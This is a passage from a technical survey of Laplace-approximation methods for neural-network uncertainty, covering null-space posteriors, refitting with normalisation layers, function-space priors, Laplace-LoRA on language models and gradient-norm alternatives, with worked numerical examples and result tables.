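| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 44,000 | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 44,000 | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 270,000 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

All three methods used the same prior precision, so sampled Laplace might have done better with a separately tuned value. On CIFAR-10, Roy and colleagues had to choose a large prior precision to get usable samples from it.

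The random walk also distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than linearised Laplace, although the differences on CIFAR-10 were small. This is surprising because the random walk, as defined, has no variance in flat directions. In the linear model with nine observations at (1, 0), it would give a variance of 0 at (0, 1), where the exact variance is 1.

The walk takes a constant factor longer than ordinary sampling, and diagonal or block-diagonal approximations of the GGN break the property that motivates it. For most users, linearised predictions are the simpler remedy. They require products with the Jacobian, but their mean is the trained network's own output, so they cannot underfit in this way.

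### Keeping only the flat directions

*Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) makes the opposite choice. Its posterior has the prior variance 1/τ in every direction of the GGN's null space and no variance in any other direction. For the linear model, this gives a covariance of diag(0, 1) instead of diag(0.1, 1). Linearised predictions have no variance on the training inputs, and a new input gets some variance unless its Jacobian is a linear combination of the training Jacobians. The compressed Lanczos score uses the same idea but treats only the directions of highest curvature as known.

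The Laplace posterior of the linearised network approaches this null-space posterior as the label noise goes to zero, so the null-space posterior is suitable for cleanly labelled images. It is overconfident when labels are noisy. If the nine labels had a noise variance of 90 instead of 1, the exact variance at (1, 0) would be 0.91, but the null-space posterior would still give 0. Miani and colleagues leave high-noise data as an open problem.

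They also prove that the two covariances differ by at most 1/(λ + τ), where λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the GGN. In the linear model the bound is 0.1, which equals the actual difference. The bound is looser for neural networks because many eigenvalues are close to zero. If λ is 0.01 and τ is 1, the bound is 0.99, almost as large as the prior variance of 1.

To draw a sample, the method takes random noise from the prior, removes every component that would change the training outputs, and adds the rest to the trained weights. Removing all those components in one step would require inverting a matrix with one row for each output of each training example. John von Neumann's alternating projections algorithm works with small batches instead. A direction lies in the null space of the full GGN only if it lies in the null space of every batch's GGN. The algorithm therefore removes the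 components that affect the first batch, then those that affect the second, and so on. It then repeats the round, because each removal can partly undo earlier ones.

Suppose a linear model has three weights and two training inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), each in its own batch. Only the third weight can change without affecting the predictions on these inputs, so the exact result for the noise (1, 1, 1) is (0, 0, 1). Removing the noise's component along the first input gives (0, 1, 1), and then removing the component along the second gives (−0.5, 0.5, 1). Another round gives (−0.25, 0.25, 1), and each further round halves the remaining error. The algorithm is slower when batches are similar, and if the two inputs were only 10 degrees apart, each round would remove about 3% of the error.

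A round takes about as much computation as one epoch of training. When the weights far outnumber the training outputs, memory use grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Miani and colleagues also derive a closed formula for the prior precision. Their derivation gives the rank of the GGN divided by ‖θ‖², but the formula they print is the reciprocal.

Tests of the null-space posterior used four image datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. On familiar test images, the posterior's accuracy and NLL matched the trained network's to three decimal places, so it did not underfit, but it did not improve the probabilities. Last-layer Laplace lowered the NLL on CIFAR-10 from 0.422 to 0.406. The null-space posterior was more useful for detecting unfamiliar images. The table shows how often each method gave an unfamiliar image higher uncertainty than a familiar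 one, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Trained network | Diagonal Laplace | Last-layer Laplace | Null-space posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.714 | 0.726 | 0.768 | 0.861 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.924 | 0.772 | 0.793 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.874 | 0.836 | 0.811 | 0.881 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.960 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.960 |

The gain over the trained network's own confidence is large in the first row and almost nothing in the others.

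For networks with many outputs, a variant that needs less computation preserves each example's loss instead of all its outputs. Miani and colleagues applied it to an image classifier with 28 million weights, trained on about a million ImageNet images in 1,000 classes. The training outputs outnumber the weights by more than thirty to one, so the full method might have found no null space. Compared with the trained network, the variant lowered the ECE from 0.136 to 0.107, but accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.6% and the NLL rose from 1.358 to 1.427. On CIFAR-10 the NLL rose much more, from 0.422 to 2.643.

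Ordinary linearised Laplace performs nearly as well as the full null-space posterior. Miani and colleagues compared the two on a network with 4 million weights trained on photographs of celebrities, testing whether each method flagged three held-out kinds of face, such as bald people, as unfamiliar. The null-space posterior scored 0.81, 0.75 and 0.66, and linearised Laplace, computed with Lanczos, scored 0.80, 0.74 and 0.64.

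### Training that stops short of a minimum

The Laplace derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, but practitioners often end training when the error on held-out data stops falling. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this mainly causes problems when the prior precision is chosen by maximising the evidence.

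The evidence depends on the size of the weights, ‖θ‖², and assumes that the weights minimise the loss. If training of the linear model had stopped when θ₁ was 0.9, half the value of 1.8 that minimises the loss with a weight decay of 1, the evidence would peak at a prior precision of 1.1 instead of 0.26. The variance at (0, 1) would then be 0.91 instead of 3.9. The variance can also be too large. In a toy regression by Antorán and colleagues, the error bars were wider than the spread of the labels.

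One method keeps the trained weights for computing the Jacobian and the curvature, but finds separate weights that minimise the linearised network's convex loss, much as in refinement. It then alternates between refitting these weights and updating the prior precision. Predictions stay centred on the trained network's output, and only their variance changes. The gap between the error bars with and without refitting grew as training continued, so longer training was not a substitute for refitting.

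Normalisation layers create a more basic difficulty because they cancel the scale of the weights before them. Halving those weights always lowers the weight-decay penalty without changing the output, so the loss has no minimum. The scale at which training ends depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

That arbitrary scale affects the error bars. Doubling the weights halves their Jacobian entries and divides their curvature by four, so a prior precision shared with other layers becomes larger relative to the curvature. Antorán and colleagues prove that the error bars no longer depend on the scale if each normalised group of weights has its own prior precision, chosen by the refitting procedure. Doubling the weights then also divides the best precision by four, which leaves the error bars unchanged.

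They tested both changes with the full GGN on networks of up to 46,000 weights, and with K-FAC on ResNet-50, which has 23 million. The table shows the NLL of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The second network replaces normalisation layers with the FixUp initialisation.

| Weights used in the evidence | Prior precision | With normalisation | With FixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | one for all layers | 0.570 | 0.412 |
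| Trained weights | one per layer | 0.567 | 0.360 |
| Refitted weights | one for all layers | 0.190 | 0.249 |
| Refitted weights | one per layer | 0.194 | 0.193 |

Refitting cut the normalised network's NLL by two thirds without changing the curvature matrix, whereas the diagonal approximation, K-FAC and the exact posterior differed by about 0.01 on FashionMNIST. Separate precisions made little difference to the normalised network, even though the theory concerns that case, but they helped the FixUp network more.

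These results support the local approximation, since the linearised network has a proper minimum even when the original doesn't. Sampled Laplace has no such convex model, so its evidence can be badly biased. Tuning the prior precision on held-out data avoids using the evidence, but with a single shared value, the error bars would still depend on the scale of the normalised weights.

### Other solutions

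The curvature at one solution contains no information about other solutions. Suppose two networks fit the training data equally well but predict 0 and 2 at an unfamiliar input, each with a Laplace variance of 0.1. If the posterior gives them equal weight, the variance at that input is 1.1, but an exact Hessian at either network gives 0.1.

Many of the other peaks can be ignored without changing any prediction. The weights (−1, −1) also give w₁w₂ = 1, so the two-weight network has a second peak that computes the same function. Reordering a layer's hidden units produces many more such copies. The number of peaks therefore overstates the problem, because missing a peak matters only if its predictions differ on new inputs.

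A deep ensemble can find such solutions by training several networks from different random weights. This multiplies the training compute by the number of networks, and it does not measure the uncertainty around each solution. In the linear model with weight decay, every network would reach the same weights, (1.8, 0), so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty at (0, 1) would be zero. A Laplace approximation around each member would add the missing variance.

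Markov chain Monte Carlo methods aim to sample from the posterior itself, without approximating it as a Gaussian. They move through the weights in many small steps, with rules that make the chain visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Given enough steps, they can follow curved valleys in the loss. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024) note in *FSP-LAPLACE* that these methods can be exact in the limit of many samples but typically take a lot of compute for large models. A finite run may also stay near one peak of the posterior if the loss between peaks is high, and so miss other solutions.

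In the celebrity-photograph test by Miani and colleagues, a deep ensemble scored 0.71, 0.74 and 0.61 on the three kinds of face, no better than linearised Laplace at 0.80, 0.74 and 0.64. On photographs of food, the ensemble scored 0.957 and linearised Laplace 0.954. These results fit the view of Daxberger and colleagues that one peak is often enough. But they cover only the detection of unfamiliar images, and the ensemble's scores have no error bars. The Lanczos methods could also store up to 300 numbers per weight, whereas an ensemble of ten networks would store ten.

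### What the weight prior implies about functions

A Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight implies particular beliefs about the network's outputs, even though it looks neutral. In a chain of ten weights, f = w₁w₂···w₁₀x, a standard Gaussian prior on each weight gives the output at x = 1 a variance of 1. Yet the output's typical size (the geometric mean) is only about 0.002, and most of the variance comes from rare, very large values. Few people would choose this distribution as their prior belief about the output. Linearised Laplace implies a different prior on the output, with variance ‖J(x)‖²/τ at input x. For the linear model this variance is (x₁² + x₂²)/τ, so the prior fixes the output at 0 when x = (0, 0), and its variance grows with distance from that point.

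Cinquin and colleagues place the prior on the function instead of the weights. They use a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions defined by a mean and a kernel. The kernel gives the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs, and it can encode that a function is smooth or repeats every year.

Their method, FSP-Laplace, replaces weight decay with a penalty on functions that the Gaussian process considers unlikely. It evaluates the penalty at a set of context points C, inputs chosen to cover where people might use the network:

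½ (f(C) − μ(C))ᵀ K⁻¹ (f(C) − μ(C))

Here μ is the prior mean and K is the kernel matrix of the context points. Training draws new context points at every step. After training, the method linearises the network and replaces τI in the posterior precision with J_CᵀK⁻¹J_C, where J_C is the Jacobian at the context points. It uses Lanczos to get a low-rank form of K⁻¹, so it never builds the large matrices.

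Suppose the linear model again has nine observations at (1, 0) that average 2, and the context points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the kernel gives the outputs at those points variance 1 each and a correlation of 0.9, the prediction at (0, 1) becomes 1.62 instead of 0, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.27. The data haven't changed, but under the new prior an observation at one input is evidence about the other.

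FSP-Laplace helped most when Cinquin and colleagues could build knowledge of the problem into the kernel. For atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, a kernel that encodes the yearly cycle and long-term trend gave a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 28.3 for linearised Laplace with the same periodic inputs. All the neural networks estimated the noise level poorly, however, and an ordinary Gaussian process had the best likelihood. For ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico, a kernel based on the physics of flow gave an error of 0.017, compared with 0.032 for linearised Laplace.

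Gains were smaller in image classification. On FashionMNIST, with context images of handwritten Japanese characters, FSP-Laplace had an NLL of 0.255, against 0.290 for linearised Laplace and 0.281 for the trained network alone. Its ECE was slightly worse than either of theirs. It separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with 99.4% accuracy, but with random context points this fell to 79.7%, about the same as linearised Laplace at 80.1%. So much of the gain in detection came from showing the network realistic unfamiliar images during training.

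FSP-Laplace also loses a main attraction of the Laplace approximation, that it can be applied to a trained network, because it requires a new training run with a different loss. Antorán Cabiscol argues for building on existing networks and calls handcrafted priors on weights "a lost cause", since nobody understands what individual weights do. Cinquin and colleagues agree that a good weight prior is virtually impossible to write down, but conclude that the prior should be placed on functions instead. The choice between these approaches depends on whether someone can write a better kernel than the one the network has learned, J(x)J(x′)ᵀ/τ. This is possible for ocean currents but much harder for photographs.

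## Does curvature-based uncertainty work on large language models?

Fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset makes it badly overconfident, and a Laplace approximation over the fine-tuned weights removes most of that overconfidence. Rescaling the model's logits by one number is much simpler and removes nearly as much. On newer and larger models, the Laplace approximation can also make accurate predictions far too uncertain. Almost all the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions.

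### Why the attempts centre on adapters

A Laplace approximation over every weight of a language model needs factors several times as large as the model, and curvature estimated from the pretraining data. Fine-tuning is an easier target. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA and gave three reasons for focusing on fine-tuning. Pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated, while fine-tuned ones tend to be overconfident. Fine-tuning datasets are small, so they leave more uncertainty about the weights. Fine-tuning also takes much less compute than pretraining, which leaves room for extra computation.

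Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction to it, called an adapter. For an input a, the layer computes

h = W₀a + W_up W_down a

W_down reduces the input to a few numbers, and W_up expands them to the size of the output. The adapter's rank is how many of these numbers there are, typically 8. In a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, W₀ has 16.8 million weights, while the two rank-8 adapter matrices have 32,768 each. Meta's 2023 model LLaMA2-7B has 7 billion weights, and its rank-8 adapters have about 6 million. The exact curvature matrix for 6 million weights would still take 144 TB to store, so adapters also need K-FAC or a similar approximation.

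The other common choice is to treat only the last layer as uncertain. According to Yang and colleagues, the only earlier Laplace approximation on a language model was by Daxberger and colleagues, who did this with a 66-million-weight model, using the rest of it as a fixed feature extractor. Yang and colleagues tested a similar version, in which only the adapter on the output layer is uncertain.

Both choices treat the pretrained weights as exactly known, so the error bars reflect only uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning.

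### Laplace-LoRA step by step

Yang and colleagues first did ordinary fine-tuning, with adapters on the query and value matrices of every attention layer and on the output layer. They trained on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, applying the loss to a single token, either the letter of the answer or the word True or False. They call the result a MAP estimate, but their settings list a weight decay of zero, so the prior played no part in training and was used only afterwards.

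The second step fits K-FAC to the adapters, treating W_down and W_up as separate linear layers. This ignores the interaction between them, which is strong because doubling W_down and halving W_up leaves the network's function unchanged. A rank-1 adapter with a single input and output is the network w₁w₂x from earlier sections, where ignoring the interaction raised the variance at x = 1 from 0.67 to 1.0.

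The third step sets the prior precision. Yang and colleagues took 100 gradient steps to maximise the Laplace evidence. When they had a validation set, they minimised the NLL on it instead.

The fourth step linearises the fine-tuned model and computes the covariance of the logits, JΣJᵀ. For a question with four choices, the Jacobian J has four rows of 6 million entries each and takes 96 MB. It would take 768 GB if it had a row for each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA2's vocabulary.

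Finally, the method samples logits from the Gaussian, converts each sample to probabilities and averages the probabilities. Yang and colleagues compared this with the probit formula, which ignores the covariances between logits. Sampling with the full covariance always had the highest accuracy and was among the best on NLL, while the probit formula was sometimes worse.

### Compressing the factors

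In each adapter, W_down has 4,096 inputs and 8 outputs, so its K-FAC gradient factor has 64 entries, but its input factor has 16.8 million, 512 times the number of weights in W_down. W_up has a gradient factor of the same 16.8 million entries and a small input factor. Each adapter would therefore need two matrices as large as the frozen W₀, which would take 8.6 GB in total for the 64 query and value matrices of LLaMA2-7B.

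Yang and colleagues replace each large factor with SSᵀ, where S has 4,096 rows and 10 columns. This reduces the 8.6 GB to 21 MB. The algorithm reads the activation or gradient vectors one at a time, appends each to S as an extra column, and uses a singular value decomposition to keep the ten strongest directions, so it never builds the large factor.

If LLᵀ is the small factor, the precision of the layer becomes (L ⊗ S)(L ⊗ S)ᵀ + τI. A standard identity gives its inverse:

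Σ = (1/τ)I − (1/τ²)(L ⊗ S)M⁻¹(L ⊗ S)ᵀ, with M = I + (1/τ)(LᵀL ⊗ SᵀS)

At rank 8, M has only 80 rows. The first term is the prior variance and the second is the reduction due to the data. Directions that the compression drops keep their full prior variance, so the method avoids the overconfidence that comes from truncating the inverse.

The compression loses accuracy because it discards curvature at every step and never recovers it. Suppose S can keep only one column, and the vectors are (2, 0) followed by nine copies of (0, 1). The true factor is diag(4, 9). The algorithm drops the first copy of (0, 1) because it is shorter than (2, 0), and drops the other eight for the same reason. The final factor is diag(4, 0), which misses the direction with the most curvature. With a prior precision of 1, the variance in that direction is 1 instead of 0.1. These errors only remove curvature, so for a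 given prior precision they can only widen K-FAC's error bars.

### The results on LLaMA2

The next table shows the NLL on six sets of questions after 5,000 training steps, with the prior precision set using the evidence. Winogrande questions require choosing which of two names fills a blank in a sentence, ARC and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage.

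| Dataset | Training questions | Fine-tuned model | Ensemble of three | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace on all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 640 | 3.15 | 2.46 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 3.28 | 2.32 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 1.26 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Winogrande, medium | 2,558 | 1.51 | 1.18 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
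| BoolQ | 9,427 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Applying the Laplace approximation to all adapters cut the negative log-likelihood by at least a third on every dataset except BoolQ, the largest, where the fine-tuned model was already well calibrated. Accuracy barely changed. A diagonal approximation gave no consistent improvement.

These gains look less impressive beside simple baselines. On the small Winogrande set, the fine-tuned model answered 67% of the questions correctly, but its NLL of 3.15 is far worse than the 0.69 of a coin flip. A forecaster who knew that accuracy and assigned 67% confidence to every answer would score 0.63. Laplace scored 0.60, so most of its gain came from lowering confidence overall, and very little from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

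Temperature scaling lowers confidence by dividing every logit by a constant chosen on a validation set. Yang and colleagues compared it with Laplace after setting aside a fifth of the training data for tuning. Laplace on all adapters had lower NLL on all six datasets, but only by 0.01 to 0.05, and lower ECE on five.

Last-layer Laplace also performed nearly as well as Laplace on all adapters once its prior precision was tuned on the validation set. On the medium Winogrande set, it cut the fine-tuned model's NLL from 2.43 to 0.56, compared with 0.55 for Laplace on all adapters. It had barely helped when the prior precision was chosen using the evidence. The two experiments stopped training at different points, but the result fits the earlier finding that tuning the prior precision hides differences between curvature estimates.

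A method that measures uncertainty about the weights should have an advantage on unfamiliar questions. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on university-style questions in computer science, engineering, law and health, where the model answered only 37% to 49% correctly. With the prior precision set by the evidence, Laplace lowered the NLL from 1.90–2.19 to 1.35–1.74. Guessing uniformly among four answers gives an NLL of 1.39, so Laplace did better than guessing only in computer science. With a validation set, both Laplace and temperature scaling did better, and their NLLs were within 0.05 of each other on every subject.

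### Larger and more accurate models

The 2023 results cover a handful of models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of nine methods, all run in the same software. It covers Qwen3, a family of open language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and versions with 2 to 8 billion weights that also read images. The tests used rank-8 adapters, 5,000 training steps and four random seeds. The methods include plain fine-tuning, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB, which learns a variance for adapter weights during fine-tuning.

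They argue that the usual tests leave little room for fine-tuning to improve accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the 8-billion-weight model scored 91.2% before fine-tuning and 91.8% after it. In such cases a Bayesian adapter takes considerable computation and mostly recalibrates answers the base model could already give. They added tasks on which fine-tuning helps more, such as matching a plotted curve to its formula, where accuracy rose from 67.3% to 96.6%.

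The results on ARC-Easy show a problem that the LLaMA2 experiments had not revealed:

| Weights | Accuracy, fine-tuned | NLL, fine-tuned | NLL, temperature | NLL, Laplace | ECE, fine-tuned | ECE, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 80.7% | 1.424 | 0.582 | 0.557 | 0.168 | 0.050 |
| 1.7 billion | 90.5% | 0.829 | 0.303 | 0.395 | 0.084 | 0.159 |
| 4 billion | 95.4% | 0.315 | 0.144 | 0.494 | 0.039 | 0.317 |
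| 8 billion | 96.6% | 0.226 | 0.105 | 0.517 | 0.028 | 0.351 |
| 14 billion | 98.0% | 0.150 | 0.074 | 0.592 | 0.017 | 0.408 |

Plain fine-tuning improved steadily with model size, while Laplace's calibration got steadily worse. From 4 billion weights upwards, Laplace had a higher NLL than the plain fine-tuned model it was meant to correct. With Laplace, the largest model answered 97.2% of the questions correctly, so its ECE of 0.408 implies that it was underconfident, with an average confidence between 0.56 and 0.62.

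A plausible cause is that the curvature nearly vanishes when a model fits its training data confidently. In a two-answer task, each training question contributes curvature in proportion to p(1 − p). If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 on all 2,251 training questions, together they contribute as much as nine questions on which it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The posterior therefore stays close to the prior, and the prior precision sets nearly all the error bars. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code, so retuning the prior precision for these models might have narrowed the error bars, but they do not test this.

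Laplace did much better on other tasks. On OpenBookQA it had a lower NLL than plain fine-tuning at every model size, although the gap was small at 14 billion weights (0.276 against 0.281). On questions about mathematical diagrams, it lowered the NLL of the 8-billion-weight vision model from 4.757 to 1.107, compared with 1.136 for temperature scaling and 1.218 for BLoB. On the curve-matching task, where plain fine-tuning was already well calibrated, it changed nothing. Samplawski and colleagues call its performance inconsistent across datasets.

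### The effect of more training data

Winogrande has nested training sets of different sizes and a shared test set, so it can show how the benefit changes with the amount of data. The table gives the NLL of the 8-billion-weight model. The last row is the NLL from giving every answer a confidence equal to the fine-tuned model's test accuracy.

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
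| Plain fine-tuning | 3.030 | 2.614 | 1.415 | 0.362 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.516 | 0.369 |
| Laplace | 0.652 | 0.605 | 0.466 | 0.338 |
| BLoB | 0.722 | 0.613 | 0.439 | 0.356 |
| Constant confidence | 0.596 | 0.551 | 0.482 | 0.407 |

Laplace improved the NLL by 2.4 with 160 training examples and by 0.02 with 10,234. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods are most useful when training data are scarce. But they trained for 5,000 steps with a batch size of four on every dataset, so the model saw each example 125 times in the smallest dataset and about twice in the largest. Some of the overconfidence on small datasets therefore comes from long training, and stopping earlier might have removed part of it.

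The last row suggests that the large improvements at the left of the table come from correcting gross overconfidence, while the small ones at the right come from information about which answers are doubtful. On the two smallest datasets, none of these methods beat giving every answer the same confidence, so their individual confidence scores did not help once the average was right. On the two larger datasets, Laplace and BLoB did beat it.

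### How fast uncertainty should shrink

In a large network, the linearised Laplace approximation predicts that epistemic variance falls more slowly than 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. For one output with a noise variance of 1, the average variance over the training inputs is exactly γ/N, where γ is the count of determined weight directions from MacKay's update. More data raise the curvature, so γ grows as more directions rise above the prior precision. If γ doubles when the dataset becomes four times larger, the variance halves, whereas it would fall to a quarter if every direction were already well determined.

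*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025), which includes linearised Laplace, found that predictive uncertainty in vision and language tasks follows scaling laws in dataset and model size, even though the 1/N guarantee does not hold for networks with more weights than the data can determine. It concluded that available datasets are typically too small to make epistemic uncertainty negligible.

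The Winogrande results don't contradict this. NLL on familiar questions can stop improving while considerable epistemic variance remains, particularly in weight directions that have little effect on the answers to those questions. Fine-tuning also keeps the pretrained weights fixed, so the data may need to determine only a few directions in the adapter.

### Unfamiliar inputs and choosing what to label

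Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned models on OpenBookQA and tested them on five subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. On physics, the 14-billion-weight model answered about two thirds of the questions correctly. Its NLL was 1.556 after plain fine-tuning, 1.108 with BLoB, 0.764 with Laplace and 0.750 with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling, which uses one number chosen on familiar data, again did as well as Laplace. Laplace's extra uncertainty helped on physics, but on the familiar OpenBookQA questions it had raised the ECE from 0.046 to 0.152.

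In another test, the smallest model learned to evaluate logic problems written as formulas, then received problems of the same kind drawn as circuits. Its accuracy fell from 85% to about 63%. Laplace did not improve calibration on the circuits, with an ECE of 0.131 against 0.126 for plain fine-tuning and 0.079 for BLoB.

Samplawski and colleagues tested the vision models by adding random noise to medical scans and examining the models' wrong answers. Plain fine-tuning left the models confident in these answers even at the highest noise level, while Laplace, BLoB and two related methods made them much less confident. Temperature scaling was competitive in this test too.

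Temperature scaling was less effective in active learning, where the model's uncertainty decides which examples people label next. The experiment used the curve-matching task. It started with ten labelled examples, trained an adapter from scratch, scored a random thousand unlabelled examples, and added the ten with the highest scores to the training set. For the Bayesian methods the score was

H[average prediction] − average of H[prediction]

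where H is the entropy of a set of probabilities and the averages run over samples from the posterior. If one sample gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the score is 0.37. If both give it 0.5, the score is 0, because the samples agree that the question is a toss-up and a label would teach the model little about its weights. Temperature scaling has only one set of weights, so it cannot make this distinction.

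All the Bayesian methods except Laplace achieved a better NLL in this experiment than the methods with a single set of weights. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that a small training set gives Laplace a poor curvature estimate, and counting the directions that the data can determine supports this explanation. The probabilities of four answers add up to one, so each question contributes curvature in at most three directions, and ten questions determine at most 30 directions among millions of adapter weights. The prior determines the variance in all the others. The active-learning result is the clearest evidence that weight uncertainty can help a language model, but Laplace, the curvature-based method, did not show this benefit.

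### Memory and speed

Yang and colleagues measured a small overhead for Laplace-LoRA. On the small Winogrande set, peak memory rose from 8.34 to 8.43 GB, and the time for 10,000 training steps rose from 8,287 to 8,442 seconds. Across the six datasets, memory use rose by 1% to 5%. They collected the factors ten times in each run, which increased the time by as much as 14%. They estimate that the single pass users need would add about 1%.

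These figures cover fine-tuning and fitting, but when Samplawski and colleagues measured prediction, Laplace used much more peak memory than plain fine-tuning, and its memory use grew much faster with model size. Every other method used about as much memory as plain fine-tuning, because the sampling methods run their ten samples one after another. Laplace was also slower than plain fine-tuning, although it runs no sampled networks.

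The Jacobian is too small to explain the memory use by itself. For a batch of four questions with two answers each, it has eight rows, or about 190 MB with 6 million adapter weights. A more likely cause is the backward pass that computes it, which has to keep the whole model's intermediate activations, whereas an ordinary prediction can discard them. If so, smaller adapters would not help much, but it might help to compute the logit variance from forward-mode passes, as Antorán and colleagues did for image classifiers.

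### Making fewer weights uncertain

*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* reduces the number of uncertain weights much further. Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, insert a small square matrix R between the two adapter matrices, so that the layer's weights become

W = W₀ + W_up R W_down

W_up and W_down come from the pretrained weights and stay fixed, so only R is uncertain. At rank 8, R has 64 weights, compared with 65,536 in a standard adapter on a 4,096-by-4,096 layer. Fixing W_up and W_down also removes the spurious flat directions created by rescaling one against the other.

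Their default takes W_up and W_down from a singular value decomposition (SVD) of W₀, which finds the directions along which the pretrained layer acts most strongly. A second version also weights these directions by how much the layer's inputs vary on the new task. They compared both with random directions and a fixed set of cosine waves on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, and LLaMA2-7B. The two SVD versions had the best accuracy and NLL in most cases. K-FAC usually gave slightly better NLL and ECE than a diagonal approximation on RoBERTa-large, but it could not make up for a poor choice of directions.

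On RoBERTa-large, the method had lower ECE and NLL than standard LoRA. It was about as well calibrated as a Bayesian LoRA based on SWAG, which estimates the covariance from the training trajectory, and stored 5 to 15 times fewer numbers. Rank-25 matrices with K-FAC require storing about 0.2 million numbers, while rank-8 adapters with SWAG require up to 9.4 million.

With so few weights, K-FAC may be unnecessary. Applying rank-8 matrices to the 64 query and value layers of LLaMA2-7B would give the model 4,096 uncertain weights, and the exact GGN, with every interaction between layers, would take 67 MB. At rank 32 it would take 17 GB. The experiments on LLaMA2-7B used ranks 32 and 64, where K-FAC is still useful.

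Like any fixed subspace, this one gives no variance to directions outside it, so unfamiliar inputs can look familiar. After fine-tuning on a grammar task, Dubovik and colleagues tested how well the SWAG version of their method detected unfamiliar text. Total uncertainty scored 0.74 at separating film reviews from the familiar sentences, where 0.5 is guessing, and the epistemic part alone scored 0.64. The same adapter without any Bayesian treatment scored 0.84.

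### From multiple choice to free text

Except for the mathematics of LoRA itself, these results come from tests in which the answer is one token from a short list. A chatbot writes hundreds of tokens, each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. This changes how uncertainty is calculated, what the probabilities mean and how to score them.

The calculation is the easiest part to fix, because an error bar on one answer doesn't require the covariance of all the logits. The log-probability of a whole answer is a single number, so computing its gradient j with respect to 6 million adapter weights takes one backward pass and 24 MB of memory. Its linearised variance is jᵀΣj, where Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights, as for any network with one output.

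Sampling is also possible, but each sample of the weights must be used for the whole answer. For example, suppose one of two equally plausible adapters gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.9, and the other gives each token 0.1. The probability of the answer, averaged over the adapters, is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Averaging the adapters separately at each token gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because it treats the weights as if they were drawn again for each token.

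Neither calculation gives the probability that an answer is true. A model may put nearly all its probability on one fact but spread it over ten ways of phrasing that fact, so that each phrasing gets about 0.1. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter B is the model's confidence in answer B. For free text, evaluators must decide which answers mean the same thing, and then which are correct, before they can compute an ECE.

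Laplace-LoRA is also limited because it estimates uncertainty only in the adapters. It holds the pretrained weights fixed and computes curvature from a few thousand fine-tuning questions. Many errors in free text come from facts that the model learned wrongly, or never learned, in pretraining. If the fine-tuning questions are about school science, the posterior can show uncertainty in how the model answers such questions, but it has no direct information about how well the pretraining data supported a date or citation that the model produces in another conversation.

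## When can the Hessian be left out altogether?

There are two ways to avoid computing an explicit curvature matrix. The simpler is to assume that every direction in weight space is equally uncertain. The error bars then don't depend on the curvature. They can still rank a classifier's predictions fairly well, but they cannot show which inputs the training data covered. The other way is to use a procedure that responds to the curvature without building the matrix, such as refitting the network or training it with noise. Most serious competitors to the Laplace approximation work this way.

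### The squared gradient norm

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, argue for leaving out curvature when estimating the uncertainty of large language models. They start from the linearised variance gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the predicted probability p with respect to the weights, and replace Σ with the identity matrix. This leaves ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient. For a written answer, they take the gradient of the average token probability, so one backward pass covers the whole text. They estimate the aleatoric part as p(1 − p), which needs only the forward pass.

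Their main reason for leaving out the Hessian is that developers rarely release the training data of language models, so anyone else must estimate the curvature from substitute text, which distorts the result. They also argue that this distortion is avoidable because the true covariance of a large model is close to a multiple of the identity. Weight decay gives every weight the same prior variance, and the data determine only a small part of weight space. In the rest of it, the damping (the prior precision τ) outweighs the curvature.

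Grünefeld and colleagues cite two methods whose results support replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. A last-layer method detected unfamiliar inputs better with the identity than with K-FAC or the GGN. A data-attribution method that used the identity on a model with seven billion weights matched EK-FAC and ran 20 times faster.

### Curvature from the wrong data

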